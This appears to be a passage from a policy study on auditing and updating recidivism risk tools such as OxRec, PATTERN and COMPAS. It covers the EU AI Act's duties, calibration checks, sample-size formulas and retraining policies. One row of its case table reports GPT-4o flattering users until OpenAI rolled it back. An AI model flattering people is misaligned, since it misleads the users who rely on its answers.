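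The finding is also fragile because there were only 12 designer samples. It fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for type of offence, ethnicity and age. When only a high rating counted as a prediction of reoffending, the gap shrank to a size chance could explain. The mix of tools also differed. Half of the designers' samples tested tools that guide an assessor's judgement instead of adding up points, compared with 28% of the independent samples, and such tools did better whoever tested them. But with the same mix, the independent studies' ratio would have been only about 3.6.

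Earlier tests of whether tool designers report better results than independent researchers had mixed results. A 2008 review by Blair and colleagues found a higher correlation between scores and reoffending in designers' studies (0.37) than in independent ones (0.28), but it left out unpublished work and counted some people more than once. Two other tests found no difference, but one was by the designers of two of the tools and the other was a master's thesis supervised by tool designers. Later, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) graded each study for bias with a standard checklist, which covers participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis but not who wrote the study.

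Readers often could not have made the comparison themselves. None of the 25 studies by a tool's designer or translator disclosed their interest in the tool, even though 6 of the 16 journals involved asked authors to disclose such interests.

One of the three researchers, Seena Fazel, later helped develop OxRec, and its developers did the Dutch validation themselves. They reported a drop in AUC and heavy overprediction, so developers sometimes publish unflattering results.

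### Four kinds of reviewer

The earlier cases show four ways of organising a review:

| | PATTERN | English and Welsh predictors | OxRec | Epic's sepsis model at Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Academics and consultants under contract | Ministry of Justice analysts | The justice inspectorate | University researchers |
| Who paid | The Justice Department, which owns the tool | The Ministry, which built the tools | The Dutch state | The university, whose hospital used the model |
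| What they had | The developers' data and code, prison and arrest records | Assessments and police records | Source code, design documents and training material, but no later offences | Scores, treatments and diagnoses |
| Who published | The Justice Department | The Ministry | The Inspectorate | The researchers, in a journal |
| Who could stop the model | The Justice Department | HMPPS | The probation organisations | The hospital |

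In every case, only the organisation using the model or its parent department could stop it. The Dutch inspectors could only recommend a pause. They noted the service's warning that stopping would badly disrupt its work. They asked the service to report on its progress every six months.

Reviewers' findings depended largely on what they had access to. PATTERN's consultants found the wrong weights by rerunning the developers' method. The Dutch inspectors found the swapped formulas by reading the code, but they could not count the people affected because they had no reconviction data. The Michigan researchers had patient outcomes and could measure the sepsis model's errors, but a hospital could not rebuild the model's first version.

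An independent reviewer is one who did not build, sell or operate the model, but it is more useful to ask what reviewers stand to lose if they find a fault. The Ministry analysts were not independent, since one of them had developed several of the tools, yet they graded the department's own OSP/C as having a "very large" miscalibration. The Michigan researchers were not strictly independent either, because their hospital operated the alert, but as a customer the hospital had little reason to protect Epic. The right to publish also matters. PATTERN's consultants work on contracts from the department that publishes their findings, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report.

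### What the EU's AI Act requires after a system is in use

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies tools that assess someone's risk of offending or reoffending for law enforcement as "high-risk". Most of its duties fall on the provider, which is the company or authority that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. The Dutch probation service wrote its own OxRec software and changed the inputs, so it is probably both provider and deployer.

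| Duty after release | Who has to act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | Tell the national authority of a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days after a death |
| Correction (Article 20) | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system once there is reason to think it breaks the rules |
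| Suspension (Article 26) | Deployer | Stop using a system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and report it |
| Orders (Article 79) | National authority | Require correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most |
| Reassessment (Article 43) | Provider | Repeat the original assessment after a substantial modification |

Under the EU AI Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act, or if it changes the system's purpose. A provider can therefore describe a yearly retraining in advance and avoid a new assessment each time, much as under the FDA's change control plans.

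These duties go well beyond any in the US cases. The First Step Act requires an annual review of PATTERN but does not oblige anyone to withdraw the tool. An order under Article 79 would also have been much faster than the Dutch service, which took seven months to pause OxRec.

But the Act relies heavily on providers checking themselves. Among the uses listed with reoffending tools, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, provides for outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems such as facial recognition. A probation service that retrained its tool would do the reassessment itself. The service that failed to notice the swapped formulas would itself have certified the software, although the Act would have required it to document its tests.

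Incident reporting suits sudden failures better than drift. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a tool gradually starts to overpredict by 30%, no single case stands out, because each person's score looks plausible. Catching this depends on the monitoring duty, but the Act exempts sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement users from that duty. A vendor selling to the police may therefore lack the outcome data it needs to detect drift.

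National authorities can demand source code only if they need it to judge whether a system complies and tests based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient. This order protects trade secrets, but in the OxRec case it would have left the most useful check, reading the code, until last.

### Dates and the exemption for older systems

The 2026 amendments, which took effect on 27 July, postponed the core rules because standards and national authorities were late:

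| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including reoffending tools (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI covered by product safety laws, such as those for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using |

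The amendments defer only the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems, set requirements for them, and assign duties to providers and deployers. The articles on monitoring and incident reports are in another chapter and formally apply from August 2026. These articles probably have little effect yet, because they concern high-risk systems and the rules defining those systems are not in force.

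OxRec has been in use since 2018, so the probation service has until August 2030 to comply, unless it makes a significant change to the design after 2 December 2027, in which case the full rules apply at once. This gives agencies a reason to leave old tools alone. If an agency finds in 2028 that its tool's weights are out of date, it has two more years to comply if it keeps them, but it has to meet every requirement immediately if it retrains and retraining counts as a significant change. The amendments do not settle whether new weights are a change of design. An agency that intends to retrain would do best to finish by December 2027.

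The Netherlands was also still preparing to enforce the Act in the summer of 2026. According to *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* ("What falls under the AI Act"; Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026), a draft law would give supervision of high-risk systems to the data protection authority. Under that draft, the Inspectorate, which found OxRec's faults, could not order the tool's withdrawal.

### Is a regression formula AI?

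All of this matters for OxRec only if it is an AI system. The Act defines one as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The probation service argued that OxRec doesn't qualify because it doesn't keep learning. The Inspectorate replied in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that adapting is optional because the definition uses the word "may". Bijlsma and colleagues, four Dutch scholars of law, AI and forensic psychiatry, agree on this point and note that most machine learning systems in use stay fixed after training.

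The harder issue is inference. The Inspectorate reasoned that Cox regression learned OxRec's weights from prisoners whose outcomes were known, as in supervised machine learning. The European Commission's guidelines exclude very simple prediction systems, such as a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be last week's average, but OxRec combines many factors, so no such rule of thumb could replace it.

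A stronger objection to calling a Cox regression machine learning is that researchers choose the factors and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network can detect from the data that young people with many convictions form a separate group. But naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call it machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that the label depends partly on the discipline and the purpose. Statisticians traditionally use such models to explain, while machine learning aims to predict new cases, as OxRec does.

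The Commission's guidelines favour a broad reading of the AI Act's definition of an AI system, but they are not binding, and some scholars think a narrower one is defensible. A broad definition could cover much everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals, although only some of those uses would count as high-risk, while a narrow one would exempt formulas that can affect a person's liberty. The EU's Court of Justice will have to decide. For reoffending tools the broad reading looks better, since the Act lists them as a high-risk use and many of them are regressions.

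The Inspectorate exempted Static-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007 because people had devised their scoring rules. This exemption is harder to defend because, as Bijlsma and colleagues point out, these tools also rest on statistical research, and the exemption for rules written by people seems intended for things like database filters. A tool that staff fill in on paper would fall outside the Act anyway, because it isn't machine-based. Dutch probation staff use Static-99R about 1,500 times a year, and their final judgement matches the combined result of the three tools in 82% of cases. Under the Inspectorate's reading, the legal duty to monitor would therefore not cover the tools with the weakest Dutch evidence.

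The Act also bans predicting crime solely by profiling a person. The Inspectorate thought that OxRec appeared at first sight to fit this description, but that the ban did not apply because a probation officer makes the final estimate. Yet some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and could decide doubtful cases. The tool's legality thus depends on the officers' judgement, and the inspectors feared that this judgement relied on the tool.

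### What US bank supervisors asked for

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, in which they asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who could get a model changed. The agencies said this depended on incentives, competence and influence. They also asked banks to compare predictions with outcomes and to review each model at least once a year.

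The reviewer could be an employee, as long as the people who built and used the model did not control the review. The three conditions describe the recidivism cases well. Singh and colleagues' results are about incentives. The Dutch probation service lacked the competence to test its own software. PATTERN's consultants had competence but not enough influence, since until 2022 the Bureau used weights they had shown to be wrong.

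Firms outside banking copied the standard too, according to RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers AI models other than generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

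The FDIC said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). A bank still has a reason to check its models, because it loses money when a loan model underestimates defaults. When a prison service's tool overestimates someone's risk, the harm falls on the person who stays in custody, not on the prison service. A purely voluntary standard would therefore probably achieve less in criminal justice than in banking.

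### The case against outside review

Cost is the most common objection, and EU legislators gave it as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It is a serious problem for small agencies. If a county closes 400 pretrial cases a year and a fifth involve a new offence, it needs two and a half years to reach the suggested minimum of 200 cases with a new offence. Five such counties reviewed together would have 400 in one year and would pay for one study instead of five. The reviewer would still have to check each county's general level of risk separately, because errors in different counties could cancel out. Much of the expense also comes from the records. The New Mexico researchers could use only a fifth of the cases they started with, and an agency's own employees would have had the same trouble.

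People who can do the work are also scarce. The EU's national authorities are late, and the OxRec investigation, the Inspectorate's first on algorithms, took from January to October 2025. But some tasks need less expertise, such as the test with invented cases that would have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas. An agency could hire a programmer to run that test every year and bring in a statistician less often.

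Privacy is harder to deal with, because a reviewer needs to know people's ethnicity to test for differential prediction by ethnicity. The 2026 amendments let deployers as well as providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data, so an outside reviewer could not rely on this permission to see them. Instead, the reviewer could write the program, and the agency could run it and return only totals for each group. The agency might run it on the wrong data or leave people out, so the reviewer should compare the totals with published caseload figures and add some invented records whose correct results are known.

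Outside reviewers can also become dependent on the organization they review. A consultant who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and so does an evaluator who needs a developer's permission to see a model. Changing reviewers regularly would help, but each new team would have to learn the data again, and PATTERN's consultants have been useful partly because they know its history. A better arrangement would be for a body that does not run the tool to choose and pay the reviewer, under a contract that guarantees the right to publish without approval.

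The last objection is that outsiders do not have to live with the results of stopping a tool. This is a good reason to leave that decision with the agency in most cases, but not to delay telling the people who rely on the scores what a check has found. If the Inspectorate had published its first findings in July 2025, when it warned the probation boards, judges could have discounted the percentages in the reports they read that autumn.

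## What evidence should lead to recalibration, retraining or withdrawal

An agency that finds a fault in its model can recalibrate it, retrain it, withdraw it or carry on. It can decide faster if it has set a trigger, meaning a finding, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to act. The published accounts of these ten cases mention no such trigger:

| Case | What failed | Who noticed | How long it took | Response |
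|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN version 1.2 | Wrong points, and weights built on faulty records | Consultants rerunning the developers' method | A year to find, 27 months to replace the weights | Rescoring, then new weights |
| PATTERN's general table for men | Overprediction for Black men compared with white men | The same consultants | Grew from 2016, full extent published in 2024 | Higher cut-point, same weights |
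| OSP/C, England and Wales | Reoffending at twice the predicted rate | Ministry analysts | Three years after adoption | Proposal for two modified tools |
| OxRec, Netherlands | Swapped formulas and other coding faults | Government inspectors | Seven years to find, seven months to pause | Swap corrected, then a pause |
| Static-99 | Norms too high, above all for older men | Its developers | Decades after most men in its data left prison | New age weights, then three sets of norms |
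| RoC*RoI, New Zealand | Imprisonment at half the predicted rate for some people on community sentences | The corrections department | 13 years from the change in sentencing law to the new version | Retraining |
| COMPAS, Wisconsin | No test against local outcomes | A defendant | Four years of statewide use | New norms and a printed warning |
| Five tools, Canada | No proper test on Indigenous prisoners | A prisoner | 18 years from complaint to ruling | Court declaration |
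| Epic sepsis alert, Michigan | Too many alerts once COVID-19 arrived | Nurses | Under four weeks | Switched off |
| GPT-4o | Flattery | Users and OpenAI staff | Three days | Previous version restored |

The nurses and the ChatGPT users noticed quickly because they could see the fault. A probation officer who reads 47% can't tell that it should be 52%. Finding the error requires comparing thousands of scores with later arrests, or reading the code.

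Michigan and OpenAI could also act quickly because they had an alternative. Better statistics would not have shortened every delay, since the Bureau of Prisons kept using PATTERN's weights after the Justice Department's own consultants had found them wrong.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| What the check finds | First response | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The software's scores differ from the formula's | Pause the affected scores, repair, rescore | Recalibrating, which can hide the fault |
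| Nobody has tested the model on some of the people it scores | Pause it for those people and test it | Treating missing evidence as a pass |
| Courts, police or hospitals have changed what they do or record | Correct the records, then check again | Changing the model first |
| Actual odds differ from predicted odds by about the same factor at every score | Recalibrate the intercept | Retraining on a small sample |
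| Predictions are too extreme but rank people as well as before | Recalibrate the intercept and slope | Correcting only the average |
| Ranking is worse than the mix of people explains, or the weights have changed | Retrain | Recalibrating alone |
| One group's rates differ from another's at the same score | Gather more data on that group, then retrain or adjust its scores separately | One correction for everybody |

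The rows are roughly in the order a reviewer should check them. The software comes first because every later test assumes that the published formula produced the scores. For example, recalibrating OxRec on Dutch outcomes could have corrected its average prediction while leaving the formulas swapped.

The middle of the table follows standard advice in medicine. *Learning from drops*, an article on cancer blood tests, recommends updating the intercept first, then the slope and then the weights, depending on how the model has deteriorated and how much new data there is.

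The AUC can fall because the mix of people has changed, so a fall alone does not justify retraining. In the example near the start, a new law diverted minor cases and the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63, although every probability was still right. A reviewer can check for this by calculating the AUC the tool would have if its probabilities were exactly right for the people it now scores. If the calculated and observed AUCs are both 0.63, the mix of people explains the drop. If the calculated AUC is 0.63 but the observed AUC is 0.58, the factors have lost some predictive power, and the agency should retrain.

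Most short-term movement in an AUC may occur without any change in how scores relate to outcomes. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, used 20,000 loans a month to study a model that predicts which US mortgages will be repaid early. Xu simulated how the AUC would have moved if the relationship between scores and early repayment had never changed. The simulation reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in the AUC in one period and 70% in a later one, although the margins of error were wide.

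Differences in calibration between groups are the hardest to repair, because the largest group dominates any correction for the whole population. Suppose a tool predicts a 50% rate for 900 men and a 20% rate for 100 women, but the men's true rate has fallen to 40% while the women's is still 20%. Recalibrating the intercept on all 1,000 people subtracts about 0.38 from everyone's log-odds. The men's prediction falls to 40.6%, close to their true rate, but the women's, which was correct, falls to 14.6%.

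In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) built three models on 2013 data to predict complications after surgery. They recalibrated the models over the next ten years whenever overall calibration worsened. The updates improved calibration for the patients as a whole. For pneumonia, they helped men, who were 91% of patients, more than women, and in later years the calibration gap between the sexes was wider than it was without updates. They also failed to close a gap in accuracy between Black and white patients that had developed over the decade. In other comparisons the updates narrowed the gaps. Because the effect varies, an agency has to repeat its group tests after every update.

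A separate adjustment for one group is easy when the law allows it. In England and Wales, the short RSR SNSV tool predicted that 0.85% of women would commit serious violence, and 0.57% did. Subtracting 0.40 from every woman's log-odds would remove that average error. Such an adjustment is much harder to justify for race, so an agency has to look for better risk factors or outcome measures, or move the cut-point and accept that the probabilities will still be wrong.

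### How many people a check needs

Before it checks anything, an agency should work out the smallest fault it wants to be able to find. If the tool predicts a rate p and the true rate is q, the number of people needed is about

n = [1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Detecting a true reoffending rate of 15% when the tool predicts 20% requires about 470 people who have completed their follow-up. The tool would predict 94 reoffenders in that group, and if it is right, chance would rarely move the count below 77 or above 111. If the true rate is 15%, the count will average about 70 and will be 77 or lower about four times in five.

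With only 200 people, the same test would detect the gap about 40% of the time, so a small agency learns very little when its tool passes.

Checking predictions of rare crimes takes far more people. Telling a true rate of 3% from a predicted 2% takes about 1,750, so an agency that releases 300 people a year would have to pool nearly six years of releases. If the rate jumped in the last of those years, the five earlier ones would dilute the change. A reliable test of OSP/C's shortfall among men aged 21 to 24 would have needed about 1,300 men, but there were 570.

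In very large samples, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. PATTERN's latest review covered 40,293 people, enough for a gap of half a percentage point to reach significance, but a gap that small does not justify rebuilding a prison system's scores.

Repairing a tool can take more data than detecting the fault, depending on the repair. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) fitted a score to a 2015 survey of US school students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. It kept ranking students equally well, with AUCs from 0.852 to 0.860, but it overpredicted suicide attempts by 21% in 2017, 9% in 2019 and 11% in 2023. They then tried to repair the score with new samples of different sizes, repeating each repair 50 times.

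With 250 new students, of whom only about 19 to 27 had attempted suicide, in every repetition adjusting the intercept worked better than re-estimating the weights. Retraining on so few people lowered the AUC by about 0.04. With 1,000 students, the intercept adjustment brought the score close to correct calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 22% to 70% for retraining. The adjustment became reliable at about 2,000 students, or roughly 160 to 225 attempts, which is close to the suggested minimum of 200 events.

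These surveys asked about attempts in the past year, so the score did not, strictly speaking, predict anything. The result also depends on the weights still being roughly right, and in the Chicago study of arrests they were not. An agency whose weights are no longer right but that has too little data to retrain should recalibrate now and retrain when it has enough.

### Checking more than once

An agency that checks four points tables for five ethnic groups runs 20 tests. If the tool is perfect, the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

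The simplest way to limit false alarms from repeated checks is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of checks. With 20 checks, that means acting only on results that chance would produce at most 0.25% of the time. This brings the overall false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but detecting a true rate of 15% when the tool predicted 20% then requires about 910 people instead of 470.

Repeatedly testing a growing dataset also raises the chance of a false alarm, though less than testing separate data each time, because consecutive tests share most of their data. In a simulation in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), ten tests at the 5% level produced at least one false alarm 21% of the time. Running each test at the 0.5% level reduced this to 3%.

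Both remedies require the agency to decide beforehand how many times it will check the data, but a sequential test does not. Suppose the tool predicts 20% for everyone and the agency worries that the true rate has dropped to 15%. The agency keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each time someone completes the follow-up without reoffending, it multiplies the product by 0.85/0.80, or 1.0625, because that result is slightly more likely if the rate is 15%. For each person who reoffended, it multiplies by 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. It raises an alarm if the product reaches 20.

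| People followed up | Of whom reoffended | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 |
| First 100 | 12 | 6.6 |
| Next 100 | 14 | 21.5 |

If the true rate is 20%, as the tool predicts, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 1.0625 = 1, so the total does not tend to grow on average. The total then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the agency checks it. If the true rate is 15%, the total reaches 20 and sets off the alarm after about 360 people on average, though the number varies a lot. To watch for a rise as well, the agency can keep a second total that bets on 25% and set both alarms at 40.

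This test is slow to detect a late change because its total includes earlier results. After 1,000 people for whom the tool was right, the total will typically be about 0.0001. If the rate then drops, the test needs about 1,400 more people to raise the alarm, instead of 360.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) avoids this problem by starting a new total at every observation and combining the totals, with less weight on the later ones. The 1 in 20 limit on false alarms still holds. In simulations the method detected changes about as often as the best competing methods, but it was much slower when only some kinds of case had changed. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses a CUSUM chart, which also accumulates evidence and signals when the sum passes a limit. The usual version resets the sum whenever it would fall below zero, so a good history cannot delay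 the alarm. However, a CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

Farran's test checks for changes in calibration, so it will never flag a tool that, like OxRec, has been wrong in the same way since its first day. Monitoring therefore cannot replace a proper validation at the start.

Xu's method also tests separately for two kinds of fault. If 300 of 20,000 mortgages are repaid early in a month, the total is evidence about the general level of risk, and which mortgages they were is evidence about whether high scores still go with high risk. An alarm about the level leads to recalibration, and an alarm about the ranking leads to a review of the model. On data from 2016 to 2025, the level alarm went off in January 2018 and the main ranking alarm never went off.

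Agencies with a two-year follow-up should also wait to enter each person's outcome until the day that person's follow-up ends, even for those rearrested earlier. Agencies learn of a rearrest within weeks but cannot count someone as a success until the two years are over. If they enter each rearrest as it happens, the early data will contain almost nothing but failures, and the test will indicate underprediction.

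### Warnings that arrive before the outcomes

An agency can monitor a tool's inputs and scores without waiting to see who reoffends. In the Netherlands, a table of average OxRec scores by time in detention might have exposed the swapped formulas in 2018, because ex-prisoners would have scored suspiciously low.

Warnings based on shifts in a model's inputs are often wrong. Dasari (2026) examined 590,000 card transactions while choosing data for the retraining experiment in *When to Retrain*. Between the first and second halves of the data, 190 of 428 inputs had clearly shifted, but fraud predictions did not consistently get worse. Diverting minor cases would likewise change the inputs of a court's tool without making any of its probabilities wrong.

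Checks on a tool's inputs can also miss the most common fault. If everyone's odds of reoffending fall by a third but their ages and records stay the same, their scores don't change either, and the inputs would not show that the tool now overpredicts by 30%.

A shift in the inputs is a reason to inspect the records and bring the next outcome check forward, but not to retrain immediately, because the shift may come from a broken data feed. If a police force stops sending its conviction records, every new arrival will appear to have a clean past, and a model retrained on those records will learn that people with clean records reoffend often.

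### Updating on a schedule or after an alarm

Several experiments in 2026 compared updating models at fixed intervals with updating them when something goes wrong. Dasari ran 3,933 simulations in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed partway through and each policy could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times. For models that stayed frozen between updates, scheduled retraining generally worked better. After a sudden change in simulated data, models retrained on schedule got 70% of cases right, compared with 61% to 62% for models retrained by two kinds of trigger. After a gradual change, the figures were 71% for the schedule and 61% and 55% for the triggers. Triggered retraining did slightly better only when the old conditions kept returning, and that difference could have been due to chance.

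One trigger fired when recent errors passed a set level, and it used most of its retraining budget responding to random noise before the real change came. The other required statistical proof of a change and barely detected gradual ones.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026) are more favourable to triggers in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*. They tested four policies on 1.35 million loans, year by year from 2010 to 2018, and assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration.

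| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 45 |
| Update when triggers fire | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 12 |

The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years. It cost 73% less than yearly retraining and kept more than half of the gain in ranking. But its probabilities were less accurate than those from yearly recalibration alone, which cost even less. The researchers also chose the trigger levels after seeing all nine years, which an agency could not do.

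Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, gave their policy two more options: alerting a person and returning to the previous model. They had predicted that it would beat simpler policies everywhere, but report that it did not. When retraining was cheap, policies that retrained often did better. When it was expensive, the new policy beat three simpler ones on four of 13 data streams. It lost to frequent retraining even on the stream with corrupted inputs, where returning to an older model should have helped most. That result probably does not apply to parole boards, because constant retraining soon removes the effect of a bad batch of data, while a model that an agency retrains every five years will be affected for five years.

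Recalibrating on very recent data can also make calibration worse. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, recalibrated models that predict clicks on advertisements. Calibration got worse in about a third of cases when the correction was fitted to the latest six hours, and in about a tenth when it was fitted to 12 hours. A small sample spread over those 12 hours worked nearly as well as all the data. Six evening hours may not resemble the next day. Similarly, a court that recalibrates on its last three months may be fitting the correction to one season or one judge's rota.

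None of these experiments includes a delay in outcomes like the one in recidivism. Dasari assumes outcomes are known at once and expects delay to hurt triggers most. In Rahman and Tabassum's test, the model learns from each year's loans before the next year begins, although a loan can default years after it is issued.

The health studies are closer to the justice system, and they support updating models sparingly. Ma and colleagues cite a study of 13.1 million later visits in which rebuilding a suicide-risk model every year gave no consistent advantage. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a kidney-injury model that stayed well calibrated for six years with one retraining and two recalibrations, each prompted by monitoring.

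A sensible rule for a risk tool would combine the two approaches. The agency would check calibration every year, recalibrate if the check fails, and retrain if the ranking has worsened or the weights have reached a maximum age. The US Parole Commission's interval of about five years is a reasonable maximum. Nobody has tested this combination on recidivism data.

### Fixed thresholds and expert judgement

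Without a threshold, nobody has to act on a warning, as the cases of GPT-4o and PATTERN showed.

Fixed thresholds also have faults. In Dasari's early runs, the same error threshold triggered all five allowed retrainings before the real change in two simulated streams, but none until after it in a third.

A threshold also works only if the test behind it can detect the fault. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, set their thresholds and rules before looking at any results. For example, they counted an AUC drop of less than 0.02 as stable and a drop of 0.05 or more as degraded. When they applied a model of loans from 2013 to loans from 2016, the AUC was stable, but the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and a single intercept shift removed 64% to 93% of the calibration error.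 Their rules pointed to recalibration before any retraining.

They also planted false changes in the data to test whether their checks would detect them. The checks responded clearly only to the largest change, which altered 9% of the outcomes, and not for every type of model. Few reviewers of recidivism tools have run such a test, though it takes little effort and shows how far a clean result can be trusted. The researchers add that they have not validated the step from finding to action, and that the rise in defaults may be partly an artefact because the dataset leaves out loans still being repaid.

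Thresholds are most useful for forcing a decision, but experts are better at choosing the remedy. An agency could commit to publishing a review within 60 days whenever a group's actual odds of recidivism differ from its predicted odds by 25% or more and chance is an unlikely explanation. England and Wales use 25% as the limit for "well calibrated". The reviewers would then choose a remedy and explain why. If a group is too small for the test, the agency should report the result as unknown and pool more years of data. It should pause the tool automatically only when the software doesn't match the published formula, because no judgement is needed to see that the score is wrong.

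### Frequent updates and equal treatment

With every update, two people with the same record can get different scores because staff assessed them in different months. Rebuilding PATTERN's weights changed the category of about one prisoner in ten. In the Chicago study, the old and new models agreed on only about half of the people in the riskiest quarter.

Some of these changes are noise. If an agency recalibrates each year on 500 people whose true risk is always 20%, chance alone will make the observed rate vary between about 16.5% and 23.5%. Someone near a cut-point could be labeled high risk one year and medium the next, although their true risk hasn't changed. Ma and colleagues saw this in 2021, when their score happened to be well calibrated and updating it mostly added error.

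This is an argument for updating a tool only when it fails a check, but it does not justify keeping an inaccurate one. If two men have the same inflated score, treating them alike means holding both too long.

How an agency introduces a new version also affects whether scores are comparable. New Zealand recalculated everyone's score at once. Wisconsin applied its new COMPAS norms only to new assessments, so two people with identical answers could have different scores on file.

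An updated tool should replace the current one only if it is shown to be better. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out rules for AI agents that would also suit risk tools. The developers freeze the new version and test it on data they have never used. It must improve on the current version by a margin set in advance, without losing more than a set amount on anything that needs protecting, such as calibration for a minority group. Lonkar measures those losses against a fixed older version, because if each update could lose 0.01 of AUC compared with the one before, five updates could lose 0.05 in total without any of them failing. Lonkar has tested the method only in a simulation.

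### Whether people do better without the tool

After a tool is withdrawn, people still have to predict who will reoffend when they decide whom to release. Most of the evidence, including that from the Minnesota committee and the studies of staff overrides described with Static-99R, suggests that they predict less accurately than a working tool does.

A 2018 paper in Science Advances found that untrained people recruited online, working from short descriptions of defendants, predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did. The tool's developer, equivant, disputed how the paper described COMPAS. The participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, whereas a probation officer has to wait two years to find out.

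These studies compare human judgment with tools that work as designed. The right response to a faulty tool depends on which of its outputs are wrong. If everyone's odds of reoffending have fallen by a third, the percentages are too high, but the scores still rank people as well as before. The agency can hide the percentages and keep using the ranks to allocate treatment places while it recalibrates, whereas withdrawing the tool would discard useful information.

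The Public Safety Assessment's violence flag in Bernalillo County ranked people only slightly better than guessing, so a court would lose very little by no longer showing it to judges.

OxRec falls in between. Its faults distorted the score for any reoffending much more than the score for violence, so on accuracy alone the service might have paused only the first. But the inspectors found that using neighbourhood and income was unlawful, which applied to both scores, so a full pause was right until the service had dealt with the finding.

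The pause is also a chance to measure unaided judgement, which hardly any agency has done properly. The Dutch service could record the estimates its staff now make, run the repaired OxRec on the same people without showing staff the results, and compare both with reconvictions two years later. It would then know whether bringing the tool back would improve on unaided judgement.

Pausing a tool does not help people it has already scored. An agency that withdraws a tool should also reassess anyone still held, supervised or refused a programme place because of a wrong score, starting with those in custody.
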